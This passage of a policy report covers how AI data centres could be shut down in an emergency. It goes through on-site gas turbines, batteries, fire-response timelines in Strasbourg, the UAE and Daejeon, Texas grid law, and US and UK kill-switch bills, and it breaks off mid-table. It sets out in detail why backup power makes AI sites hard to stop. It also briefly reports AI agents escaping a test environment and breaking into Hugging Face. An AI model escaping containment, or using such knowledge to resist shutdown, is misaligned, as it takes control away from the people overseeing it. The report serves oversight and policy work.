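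There are at least three ways to cut off power from the turbines. Staff can shut them down one by one, someone can open the breakers on the lines from Southaven, or, most simply, the gas supplier can close a valve. Cleanview describes the supply as a small domestic gas line, which is surprising, because turbines producing 1.3 GW would burn about 300 million cubic feet a day. Whatever the line's size, the gas left in it after the valve closed would probably last only minutes. But some types of turbine at the site can also burn liquid fuel if the owner has equipped them for it, and Focal News mentions diesel generators as backup, so the site might still have power after the gas ran out.

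Different bodies control or regulate these power supplies. TVA is a federal body, Mississippi's regulators oversee the turbines, and SpaceXAI controls the batteries. The halls are in Tennessee. A court in one state might not be able to order every step needed for a complete shutdown.

In May, as part of the pollution lawsuit, the civil rights group NAACP asked a court for an emergency order to shut down the turbines. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. Colossus 2 had no other source of power then, so the order would have stopped the whole campus once its batteries ran down. With the new connection, the same order would leave about four fifths of the campus running, if Musk's figure is right.

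From inside the site, staff could cut off the grid, turbines and batteries together by opening the breakers where the lines enter a data hall. The Megapacks stand outside the halls, so their power enters through the same switchgear as the turbines' power. A UPS in the next room, as in an ordinary data centre, would be downstream of those breakers and would keep supplying power. It is not public whether Colossus 2 also has UPS units or rack batteries. If it has none, its staff could stop a hall in a fraction of a second. To stop all the halls, they would have to open many breakers, because a medium-voltage line typically carries 10 to 40 MW and 1,230 MW would take at least 30 lines.

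### How common each design is

Unlike either campus, most data centres run on grid power with a UPS and diesel generators in reserve, as the sites in Northern Virginia do.

On-site generation is growing quickly from a small base. Cleanview says xAI's was the first major data-centre project to rely on it and inspired many others. Its main attraction is that it can be faster than waiting for a grid connection. Colossus 1 opened four months after its first mobile generators arrived, while a new site in Virginia or elsewhere on PJM's grid could wait more than five years to connect. Vincent (2026) reports in *Power First*, from an industry conference, that generation at data centres is changing from a backup into a permanent source of power.

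Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis repeat the firm's forecast that data centres with their own generation will exceed 40 GW by 2028, about 30 times the turbine capacity at Southaven in May. The firm sells data to investors in this industry and was right early about Colossus 2, but its forecast looks two years ahead and includes many sites that nobody has built yet. Some of the sites' owners will probably also connect to the grid later, as SpaceXAI has done. SpaceX is already seeking grid power for Colossus 3, planned in Arizona, and says it would pay for $3.6 billion of upgrades, according to Voltgrid News.

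There is no similar count for halls without backup. The Wisconsin campus shares the Fairwater name, but Microsoft's explanation depends on the strength of Atlanta's grid, so it may not apply there. Few places can offer several hundred megawatts at 99.99% availability, which limits how widely the design can be used.

### Are AI sites getting harder to switch off?

Disconnecting the grid would stop an AI site with no backup at once, and an ordinary site when its diesel ran out. Colossus 2 can keep running on gas for as long as its supplier will sell it. If even half of the forecast 40 GW is built, many more sites will be able to do the same.

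Microsoft's Atlanta site, which has about two thirds as much computing power as xAI's Memphis site by Epoch AI's estimates, shows that a large AI site can operate without the equipment that delays a shutdown when the power is cut. Both companies wanted to get chips running sooner and for less money. Microsoft found a strong grid and saved the cost of backup, while xAI faced a long wait for a connection and built a power plant. Neither was trying to make its site easier or harder to stop, so whether new sites become easier or harder to stop depends on how quickly utilities can connect them.

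New grid rules could also change the Atlanta design, because a hall without a UPS stops drawing power when the voltage dips. NERC expects to add a ride-through minimum in 2027, and to meet it, a site like Atlanta's might need batteries that can run its chips for a few seconds. An owner who has to buy batteries may well buy enough for several minutes.

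## Strasbourg and the UAE: how long it took to cut power in a fire

When a data centre catches fire, people have to shut off every source of power in it quickly so that firefighters can use enough water. In Strasbourg in 2021, this took at least an hour and a half from the order to cut the power, even though the owner, the utility and the fire service were all trying to do it. Records of later fires in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and South Korea give fewer times but cover more of what happened before the fire and after the power was cut.

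### Strasbourg, 10 March 2021

OVH, a French company now called OVHcloud, rents out servers and storage. At its site in the port of Strasbourg, two 20-kilovolt lines fed four data-centre buildings, SBG1 to SBG4, with generators and lead-acid batteries as backup. A guard and two technicians were on duty on the night of the fire. The times below come from the *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French government bureau that investigates industrial accidents.

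| Time | What happened | Minutes since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fires start almost together in a UPS room and a battery room of SBG2, and the alarm sounds | 0 |
| 00:42 | The guard calls the fire service | 7 |
| 00:52 | The fire service alerts the utility, Strasbourg Électricité Réseaux | 17 |
| 00:58 | The order goes out to cut the site's power | 23 |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive | 24 |
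| 01:13 | OVH cuts SBG2's backup supply | 38 |
| 01:27 | The utility's on-call team arrives | 52 |
| 01:28 | OVH cuts the backup supply of the other three buildings | 53 |
| 01:42 | The whole first floor of SBG2 is on fire | 67 |
| 01:50 | The utility cuts the feed at its own substation | 75 |
| 02:14 | SBG2 still has current | 99 |
| About 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate | 115 |
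| 03:28 | The site has no current left | 173 |

TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* quotes the fire service as saying that its crews arrived to find electric arcs more than a metre long around the outer door of the power room. The crews set up one hose while they waited for the power to go off. By 01:42 they could no longer stop the fire from climbing to the upper floors, and the utility's feed stayed on for another eight minutes.

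Nobody was hurt. The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the 12 rooms in SBG1, and about 3.6 million websites went offline. BEA-RI lists the slow power cut among the reasons the fire spread, along with a building designed to let outside air flow through, the lack of automatic extinguishers and a shortage of water.

### Why it took so long

Making the site safe meant disabling the generators, cutting the utility's supply and waiting for the batteries to run down. OVH's staff had to disable the generators first because the generators' controls responded only to a loss of supply, not to a fire. If the utility had opened its breaker before then, the engines would have started and sent power back into a burning building.

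BEA-RI doesn't define the "backup supply" that OVH cut at 01:13 and 01:28. It was probably the generators, because SBG2 still had current an hour later and BEA-RI attributes this to the batteries. It is also unclear whether any generator ran that night. BEA-RI writes in the French present tense that the generators start automatically despite the fire, which could describe what they did or how OVH had set them up.

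The utility took 58 minutes from the fire service's call to cut its supply. Before its team arrived, the utility said it couldn't work at the smaller substation that fed SBG2 because that substation belonged to OVH. When the team reached the site 35 minutes after the call, the fire was too close to OVH's substations for anyone to work there, and the team couldn't get permission to cut the power at that point. The utility instead cut its supply by remote control at its own substation further upstream.

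A remotely controlled breaker could, in principle, have opened at any time in the previous hour. Travelling, finding a place to cut the power and getting permission seem to have taken most of the 58 minutes. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, since opening the wrong feeder cuts off someone else, but a plan agreed in advance could have identified the right feeder.

After 01:50 only the batteries were still supplying power. Nobody on the scene knew exactly how long they would last, so the crews didn't know when they could safely start using more water. The utility estimated about 20 minutes. This roughly fits the firefighters' log, in which they still recorded current in SBG2 24 minutes after the cut.

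BEA-RI also found that the site had no general cut-off that people could easily reach in a fire. According to Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud's data center fire* (2022), it is common practice to leave out an obvious switch. A rough calculation shows what one might have saved, if someone had used it as soon as the order went out at 00:58:

- A control that opened the utility's feeds and blocked the generators would have left the batteries running until about 01:20, more than an hour earlier than BEA-RI's estimate of 02:30.
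- A control that also opened the output of every UPS would have cut off the servers at once, although the crews would still have had to deal with charged batteries.

### Two accounts of when the power went off

The fire service wrote its own report. In *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, Donelan (2022) used press coverage to share the service's main findings with other network engineers. These findings differ from BEA-RI's in several places.

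| | BEA-RI | Fire service |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's team arrives | 01:27 | 01:20 |
| Utility's supply is off | 01:50 | 03:28 |
| Current in the UPS units | Batteries last about 20 minutes after the cut | Still present at 03:28 |

Data Center Dynamics, covering BEA-RI's findings, gave a third time for the utility's cut, 01:30. This looks like a mistake, because BEA-RI's report gives 01:50 both in its chronology of the fire and in its separate account of the utility's work. BEA-RI also spoke to the utility, which was in the best position to know when its own breaker opened, so 01:50 is the most reliable time for the loss of the utility feed.

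BEA-RI repeats 03:28 as the time from which the site had no current, but elsewhere estimates that the site was safe by about 02:30, and it doesn't reconcile the two. Perhaps the supply went off earlier and the firefighters could only confirm it at 03:28.

The batteries may also have lasted longer than the utility expected. For a 20-minute battery to last the 98 minutes from 01:50 to 03:28, the load would have to fall to about a fifth of its normal level. That could well have happened as the fire destroyed the servers. Or the UPS units may have had no equipment left to power but still held charge, which would be enough for a fire crew to treat them as live.

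Neither account records when the servers lost power, which is the time that matters for stopping a computation. Data Center Dynamics reported that several customers said their services kept running well into the early hours while the building burned. Servers in the three other buildings could have run normally until the utility cut the power at 01:50, and then for as long as their batteries lasted. In SBG2, the fire must have stopped many of the servers before a loss of power could.

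### What the investigators recommended

BEA-RI concluded that a data centre's operator should be able to isolate the site from the grid without waiting for an outside company. It recommended that OVH write and practise emergency procedures for making the electrical equipment at Strasbourg safe. It also thought that fire services should have a plan for each data centre and test it regularly. The Strasbourg fire service had no such plan for this site.

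According to the report, operators hesitate to cut the power to a data centre because this stops the service for thousands of users, some of whom may be vital. BEA-RI wanted operators to plan for such a shutdown when they design the buildings and computer systems, because it takes too long if nobody has prepared for it.

In its formal reply, OVH (2022) wrote that it was introducing procedures to cut the power quickly and had rewritten its documents on electrical equipment and cut-offs so that fire crews could understand them. It had arranged for fire services to visit every site within four months of the fire. It was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones.

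The zones are meant to spare customers whose servers are nowhere near the fire. They should also make a cut easier to order, since each one would affect fewer customers. OVH's reply doesn't include a target time for a cut or the result of any exercise, so it is unknown how much faster OVH would cut the power at Strasbourg today.

### The UAE, 1 March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, divides its UAE region into three availability zones, each a separate group of data centres. On 1 March 2026, drones struck a data centre in one of them and started a fire. The fire department shut off the generators as well as the utility supply, which dealt with the backup-power problem that had delayed the work in Strasbourg.

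AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), the company's public log of faults, does not show how quickly they did so. These are its entries for the first zone, converted to UAE time.

| UAE time | What AWS reported |
|---|---|
| About 16:00, according to a post the next day | The zone lost power |
| About 16:30, according to a post that evening | Objects struck the data centre |
| 16:51 | First notice of a fault |
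| 17:19 | First mention of a power problem |
| 21:41 | The fire department has shut off the supply and the generators, and AWS is waiting for permission to restore power |
| 06:01 on 2 March | AWS still can't estimate when power will return |

According to the log, the power went off half an hour before the strike. Both times are approximate and at least one must be wrong, so they can't be used to calculate the delay. If the strike was at 16:30, the zone had a power problem within 49 minutes. But the drones may have damaged the supply before the fire crews reached it, and AWS later reported that the strikes had disrupted power delivery. AWS also doesn't mention the UPS batteries, so knowing when the power was cut would still not show when the servers stopped.

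The log has more detail about what happened afterwards. More than five hours after the strike, AWS was still waiting for the authorities' permission to switch the power back on, whereas data-centre staff in Virginia could return to the grid whenever they chose. The last part of a shutdown is keeping the power off, and in this case that depended on an official's authority over the site and needed no equipment to enforce it.

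AWS reports that its S3 storage service, which spreads data across the region's zones, kept operating normally after the first zone lost power. Customers who ran their applications across several zones weren't affected at that stage either. S3 began to fail only when a second zone also had problems.

In September 2026 AWS announced that it couldn't restore access to data and resources held only in the first zone. Physical damage was probably the reason, not the power cut, since the log includes reports of structural damage and water from firefighting.

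### Daejeon, 26 September 2025

The National Information Resources Service runs computers for the South Korean government. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the service had decided to move its lithium-ion UPS batteries from the computer rooms to a basement because of the fire risk. A fire broke out during the move. Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* reports that the fire authorities received the call at 8:20 p.m.

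No official account gives a time for cutting the power, but the state audit agency found in September 2026 that the contractors had taken the battery racks apart without fully disconnecting them. Soon after the fire, however, the service had said that workers cut the power and sparks appeared 40 minutes later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Fire Targets "Aged Battery" as Police Launch Dedicated Investigation Team*. Both accounts could be partly true if the workers opened only one of the UPS's breakers and believed the whole system was off.

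The auditors also found that staff ignored their own fire manual. Staff didn't cut the power to the computer room before the firefighters arrived, and they asked the firefighters to limit their use of water. According to the Interior Ministry, the service shut down 551 systems as a precaution against heat damage. How long the shutdown took isn't public.

Five months before the fire, the fire agency decided to inspect the data centre, but an official turned it away because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). During the fire, the building's blueprints were hard to obtain, as The Asia Business Daily reported from a parliamentary hearing. AI companies have their own reasons to keep outsiders away from their server rooms and to keep floor plans private, so a crew sent to shut down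 an AI data centre could face the same difficulties.

### How an AI emergency would differ

Some of the delay in Strasbourg came from the fire and would not occur in an AI emergency. Without smoke and electric arcs, staff could have walked to the switchgear and opened the breakers, and the utility's team could have worked at OVH's substation if OVH had let it in. Firefighters also need the batteries to be dead, which isn't necessary to stop a computation. Willing staff who knew the building could probably have stopped the computing at a site like Strasbourg within minutes.

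The problems of ownership and planning would remain. The utility refused to touch a substation that belonged to its customer, and a utility might well refuse an official who called about a dangerous AI system for the same reason. Crews would still need to disable the generators first, and they would need to know where the breakers were and how long the batteries would last.

An AI emergency would also lack some things that sped up the response in Strasbourg. The guard saw thick black smoke two minutes after the alarm and called the fire service five minutes later, with no need to debate whether there was a fire. Evidence that an AI system has become dangerous may be much less clear, and there is no equivalent of a fire brigade that has crews on duty all night and a number everyone knows.

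Cooperation made the biggest difference. OVH's staff disabled the generators because their own building was burning. If they had refused, or if nobody had been able to reach them, the generators would have started when the utility cut the power at 01:50, and the undamaged buildings could have kept computing until the fuel ran out. A company told to switch off a profitable model, in a building where nothing looks wrong, has much more reason to object. Even in Daejeon, with a fire in the room, staff worried about the equipment asked the firefighters to use water sparingly.

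The responders in Strasbourg also knew which building was on fire, whereas people trying to stop an AI system might first have to find out where it is running.

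## Texas: a law that lets the grid disconnect data centres

In Strasbourg, the utility took nearly an hour to find a place where it could cut off its customer's power and to get permission to do it. Texas now makes its utilities plan how to disconnect a large new customer before that customer connects. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, has been nicknamed a "kill switch" for data centres. It lets the grid disconnect them only in an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity, and a data centre can comply fully while it keeps computing on its own generators.

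### Which data centres, and in what emergency

When power plants can't meet demand, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, orders utilities to cut off some customers so that the whole grid doesn't collapse. Engineers call this firm load shed. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, these cuts left millions of Texans without power in freezing weather, some for days. The new law is partly an attempt to avoid a repeat.

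The nickname comes from the part of the law about firm load shed, which covers customers that connect to the high-voltage transmission network after 31 December 2025. The utility must have a protocol for curtailing each customer's supply, and must have any necessary equipment in place before the customer connects. The law doesn't specify the equipment, but a breaker that the utility can open from its control room is the obvious choice. The utility has to confer with the customer "to the extent feasible", but the law sets no minimum notice. Industrial customers and gas facilities that the state classes as critical are exempt.

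The firm load shed provision sets no minimum size for customers. The 75 MW figure in many descriptions of the law belongs to other parts of it. In *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the law firm Butler Snow also reads the provision as covering every non-critical customer that connects at transmission voltage after 2025.

The law also covers backup generators. A new or expanded site of more than 75 MW must tell its utility about any generators that can carry at least half of its demand but can't export to the grid, and the utility tells ERCOT. In an emergency, ERCOT first uses up the reserves it can buy on the market, except those that steady the grid's frequency. It can then have the utility order the site to run its generators or reduce its demand.

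The law also creates a voluntary scheme that pays customers of at least 75 MW to cut their demand. Utility Dive reports that they can do so by switching to backup generation. Separate conditions apply to a data centre that shares a site with an existing power plant. The table includes the first major case of that kind, which the state's Public Utility Commission decided in July 2026.

| Power | Who it covers | When | Notice | What the site must do |
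|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm load shed | Transmission-voltage customers connected after 2025 | Deliberate blackouts | None specified | Lose some or all of its grid supply |
| Backup or curtail | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with enough backup | Market reserves have run out | "Reasonable" | Run its generators or reduce its load |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | An expected emergency | At least 24 hours | Stay off until the alert ends or it is safe to return |
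| Conditions on a shared site | One 260 MW AI data centre | Grid emergencies | 60 minutes, when practicable | Curtail its full load within 30 minutes |

Under the compulsory powers in the first two rows, ERCOT sends the order to the local utility, which then deals with the customer.

### The commission's decisions in 2026

The 260 MW data centre is the second the developer Crusoe has planned beside a Texas wind farm. Together the two would draw about 525 MW, but the wind farm can produce at most 265.5 MW. Crusoe argued that the first data centre was already required to cut its power use in an emergency, and that shutting off the second as well was disproportionate. The commission disagreed, according to Utility Dive. If the second data centre stayed on while the first went off, it could take the power the first had stopped using, and the grid would gain little.

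The order requires someone to open a breaker if the site can't reduce its load any other way. The operator may commit to a faster, ten-minute response, but will receive no payment for curtailing.

The commission also adopted general rules for connecting large customers in September. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and extended some deadlines. It couldn't have dropped the requirement to disclose backup generators, because that requirement is in the statute.

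In another July decision, the commission voted 5–0 for ERCOT's ride-through rules, which seem to have the opposite aim, since they require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. According to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, a data centre that drops off the grid in a disturbance could face an order to disconnect, and technology companies say that complying could cost billions of dollars.

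The two sets of rules are compatible because Texas wants data centres to disconnect from the grid when ERCOT asks and to stay connected otherwise. A grid operator can plan for a reduction it has asked for, but not for sudden disconnections like those in Virginia.

### Why the computers can keep running

According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the law's sponsors wanted to manage growth in electricity demand without putting the supply at risk. ERCOT expected 130 to 150 GW of additional demand by 2030, on a grid that peaked at 86 GW in 2024.

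Suppose ERCOT is 1,000 MW short on a hot evening. It could cut off about 200,000 homes or disconnect ten 100 MW data centres. If the data centres switch to their diesel generators, the shortage ends just as it would if they shut down, and their owners lose only some fuel, so there is no reason for the law to require the computers to stop.

A disconnection would halt a site like Microsoft's near Atlanta, which has no backup power for its chips, but an ordinary data centre would keep running on diesel generators. Most grid shortages end within hours.

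A 100 MW site with only 50 MW of backup generators could arguably obey a "backup or curtail" order just by starting them, since the statute requires one or the other. It could then keep computing at full power while still drawing half of that power from the grid. If it were completely disconnected during firm load shed, it would have to shut down about half its load.

The law barely applies to sites with no grid connection. ERCOT told Utility Dive that these sites would generally fall outside its connection process, though they might still have to register with the commission.

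The law can therefore stop computation at some sites, but their owners have a good reason to add enough backup power to keep running. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote after the July decision that building a data centre beside a power plant in Texas "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He meant equipment that could carry the whole load for a meaningful time, and he called this an untested assumption.

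For the 260 MW data centre, running through a four-hour emergency would take

260 MW × 4 hours = 1,040 megawatt-hours,

or about 280,000 litres of diesel at the rate used earlier. That is nine or ten road tankers, which is easy to store on a site of that size. If Talley is right, the threat of disconnection will lead owners to install the very equipment that makes disconnection ineffective as a way to stop an AI system.

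The law would also be hard to use against a dangerous AI system, because ERCOT has these compulsory powers only when electricity is short. If a system became dangerous when power was plentiful, nothing in the law would let ERCOT or a utility disconnect the data centre running it.

### What a shutdown order could use

The preparations would still help someone who did have the authority to stop an AI system in Texas, because a utility with a new data centre on its network should already know which breaker to open and have a way to operate it. The utility's part of the work could then take a few minutes instead of most of an hour, as it did in Strasbourg. It could take seconds if the control is remote and the staff have practised.

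ERCOT should also know from the disclosures which large new sites have enough generators to keep running, so officials could see where they would have to disable the backup as well as open the grid breaker. But the duty to disclose applies to generation, so it may not cover UPS or rack batteries, and it excludes generators that power less than half the site or can export power. The law also keeps customers' details confidential, so another agency might need permission to see them.

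The law leaves a larger gap for data centres that connected before 2026, because its firm load shed provision doesn't apply to them. Some may have suitable breakers anyway, but the law doesn't require their utilities to install any.

Even at a new site, the utility's switch would leave the backup power connected, so a shutdown order would also have to bind the owner. Senate Bill 6 does not provide for such an order. Some American and British AI bills, covered in the next section, would create that kind of authority.

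There appears to be no public report of ERCOT or a Texas utility using either compulsory power on a data centre. This is unsurprising because the firm load shed provision covers only sites that connected this year, and ERCOT rarely sheds firm load. As a result, nobody has published a measured time from ERCOT's order to the opening of the breaker.

### Federal orders to run the generators

The US Department of Energy has gone further than Texas in treating data centres' backup power as a resource for the grid. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary require electricity to be generated or delivered in an emergency. At the end of June 2026, with a heatwave forecast, the department authorised PJM to order customers' backup supplies into service. The department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), dated 3 July,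 extended that authorisation at PJM's request.

The order covered standby generators, batteries and other backup at data centres and other large customers. PJM could use them only as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of energy emergency, when it would otherwise have to cut off customers. Hospitals, emergency call centres, air traffic control and similar sites were exempt. PJM had to notify the department within a day of using the power.

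The US Energy Department gave PJM permission to order data centres to use backup generators, although the headline of Hale (2026), *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, suggests that the department ordered every data centre to do so itself. According to the extension, conditions on the evening of 2 July "nearly compelled" PJM to issue the order, which implies that it did not.

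The Texas law lets a site choose between running its generators and reducing its load, whereas the federal order requires the generators to run. A data centre that shut down would relieve the grid just as much, but the Department of Energy wanted to add supply. PJM asked for a similar order in May. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* described it as permission to curtail data centres, but PJM had asked for them "to rely on power generated by those facilities", meaning their own backup plants.

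Such orders became common in 2026. TMIA's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* lists similar ones in January for PJM, two Duke Energy utilities and ERCOT, so Texas data centres with backup have come under federal as well as state authority. The Department of Energy gave PJM the power again in mid-July and, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), on 1 September. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports another order in October. The American Public Power Association says backup generation did run in February, when the department issued three orders for Florida during a cold spell.

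The mid-July order expired at 11:59 p.m. on 21 July. Eight hours later, the line fault in Northern Virginia moved almost 4,000 MW of data centres onto their backup power. This changed the grid's load much as the order would have allowed PJM to do, but PJM hadn't asked for the change and already had enough power.

*Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026), the Department of Energy's announcement of that order, estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. The department regards this as spare capacity that could prevent blackouts. The figure also roughly indicates how much load, in data centres and elsewhere, could keep running after a grid disconnection.

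### Warnings and contracts

Utilities can sometimes curtail a large customer without a new law. The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning* reports, citing two people, that Entergy told Amazon it would have to start disconnecting the company's Mississippi data centres at peak times to supply other customers. A data centre facing regular disconnections has even more reason to invest in backup power than one in Texas, where firm load shed is rare.

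Other utilities write curtailment into the contract, as the Tennessee Valley Authority has reportedly done for Colossus 2. *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* (Lutz, 2026) describes an agreement for a 3.2 GW OpenAI data centre near Savannah, Georgia, with 1 GW of "flexible demand response". If the utility called on all of it, the site could still draw 2.2 GW from the grid, and would have to get the other 1 GW elsewhere or slow some of its computers.

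## American and British proposals for ordering an AI shutdown

The Texas law and the federal orders apply only when electricity is short. Officials would need some other legal authority to stop a dangerous AI system when electricity is plentiful, and legislators in Washington and London have proposed some. The American bill would bind AI companies and does not cover electricity, while the British amendments name data centres. Neither proposal appears to have become law by the start of December 2026.

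### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill's text is dated 13 July, so a draft existed before the public heard about the break-in, although Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) presents the break-in as the event that prompted the bill.

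The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the head of its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would also have to require each company to keep the ability to stop running the system for users, end their access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the system or giving it fewer chips.

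The bill does not mention electricity, data centres, generators or batteries. It uses the word "backup" once, for a substitute that would take over from the AI system. A company could therefore comply using only software. This is a good method for a willing company because one command can stop every copy the company controls. But the command works only if the software still responds to it, and the bill does not require a second method in case the first fails. The department could require one when it writes the detailed rules.

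The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This includes unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and loss of control, so the Secretary could act before anyone died. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident.

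The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, though the Secretary could presumably write one into the order. The company must "as soon as practicable" preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records. It must also notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order. The duty to preserve records is a reason to shut down in an orderly way, because a sudden power cut would leave the stored weights intact but could destroy records still in the servers' memory.

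The bill sets exact deadlines for other steps. A company has 15 days to report an incident, so if the department relied on that report, a dangerous system could run for two weeks before anyone in government knew. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the request does not suspend the order. It has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that this may exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the break-in does count, because the bill's definition of one kind of test requires "a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs.

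Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. A company that earned the minimum $500 million a year would take in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the fine would be nearly 15 times its revenue. But the break-even point is

$20 million × 365 days = $7.3 billion a year,

and a company earning more than that from the system would take in more each day than the maximum fine. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would probably find a judge's order harder to ignore.

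In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before new members take their seats in January. Otherwise the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy's Senate bill had no timetable for a vote.

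California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts the order among recent proposals to require a kill switch. A governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so a binding duty on AI companies would probably need a law.

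### Last-resort powers over British data centres

The British proposal would add a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which updates the rules for protecting important computer networks. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the first version, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), with 11 Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent co-sponsors. The Commons passed the bill on 16 June without the clause. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

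The Lords version would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State, a senior minister, the power to order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised important networks, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The risk could be to human life on a large scale, to essential services or to national security.

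The amendment, unlike the American bill, deals with preparation inside the building. Regulations would have to require data-centre operators to have the "technical infrastructure" needed to obey a shutdown direction. The amendment doesn't mention electricity or backup power, but "technical infrastructure" could cover an EPO control that opens the UPS outputs and another that keeps the generators from starting. Operators would also need a secure channel to receive the minister's direction and would have to hold regular exercises. BEA-RI recommended much the same after the Strasbourg fire.

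An operator who failed to meet the requirements in the regulations could face up to two years in prison. The text doesn't separately make it a crime to ignore a shutdown direction, so the regulations would need to do that. The regulations could also let officials close the premises or turn off the systems themselves if the officials reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules or about to.

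| | AI Kill Switch Act | Lords amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
| Who has to obey | Large AI companies | Data-centre operators and AI providers |
| Deadline for stopping | None | None, though regulations could set one |
| Required preparation | Ability to stop the system and shut it down | Equipment, secure communications and exercises |
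| Electricity or backup power | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

The British amendment would also require an operator to report on the incident after a shutdown and take steps to prevent another before it could resume. This would create a legal requirement to wait, similar to AWS's wait in the UAE for official permission to restore power.

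Sobel's version would also require planning and licensing authorities to take account of government guidance on using their powers to help data centres comply. A council could then ask about shutdown equipment before a data centre is built, when the equipment is cheapest to install.

### Why the British government refused

The British government rejected the proposal in September. It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if the same systems remained available or were developed abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

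This is a good argument against relying on the shutdown power, because most of the largest AI data centres are in other countries, but it is a weaker argument against having the power at all. If a dangerous system were running in a data centre in Slough, the minister's order would stop it there, and no foreign government could easily do so. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Clement-Jones sees the power as a vital safety net, while others in the industry also want British firms to depend less on foreign technology.

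*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that UK ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. Government amendments published the same day in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister order certain organisations to disable or stop using a supplier's goods or services if these put national security at risk, wherever in the world the supplier is.

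A minister could use this power to make an electricity company stop using a foreign AI service. The direction would go to the customer, so the service would keep running for everyone else. The power might also apply to a data centre's operator, but only over equipment or services that someone else supplied. A direction must also allow a reasonable time to comply, which suits removing a risky product better than responding to an emergency.

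On 19 October the government tabled another amendment, on learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere and test their systems. Its date shows that the bill was still before Parliament in late October. The Lords had considered the bill in a Grand Committee, where there are no votes and a single objection blocks an amendment. Supporters of the shutdown power would have to propose it again at a later stage.

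### The ladder with the power cut at the bottom

In the Brown University white paper that ranks grid disconnection last among six responses, Colgan and colleagues ask how anyone would carry out an order to cut the power. They conclude that current US proposals concentrate on who should decide. Their ladder of responses is outlined below.

| Step | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
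| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the system | Nobody notices it |
| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily and revoke its access | Developer or cloud provider | Some of its access is unknown to them |
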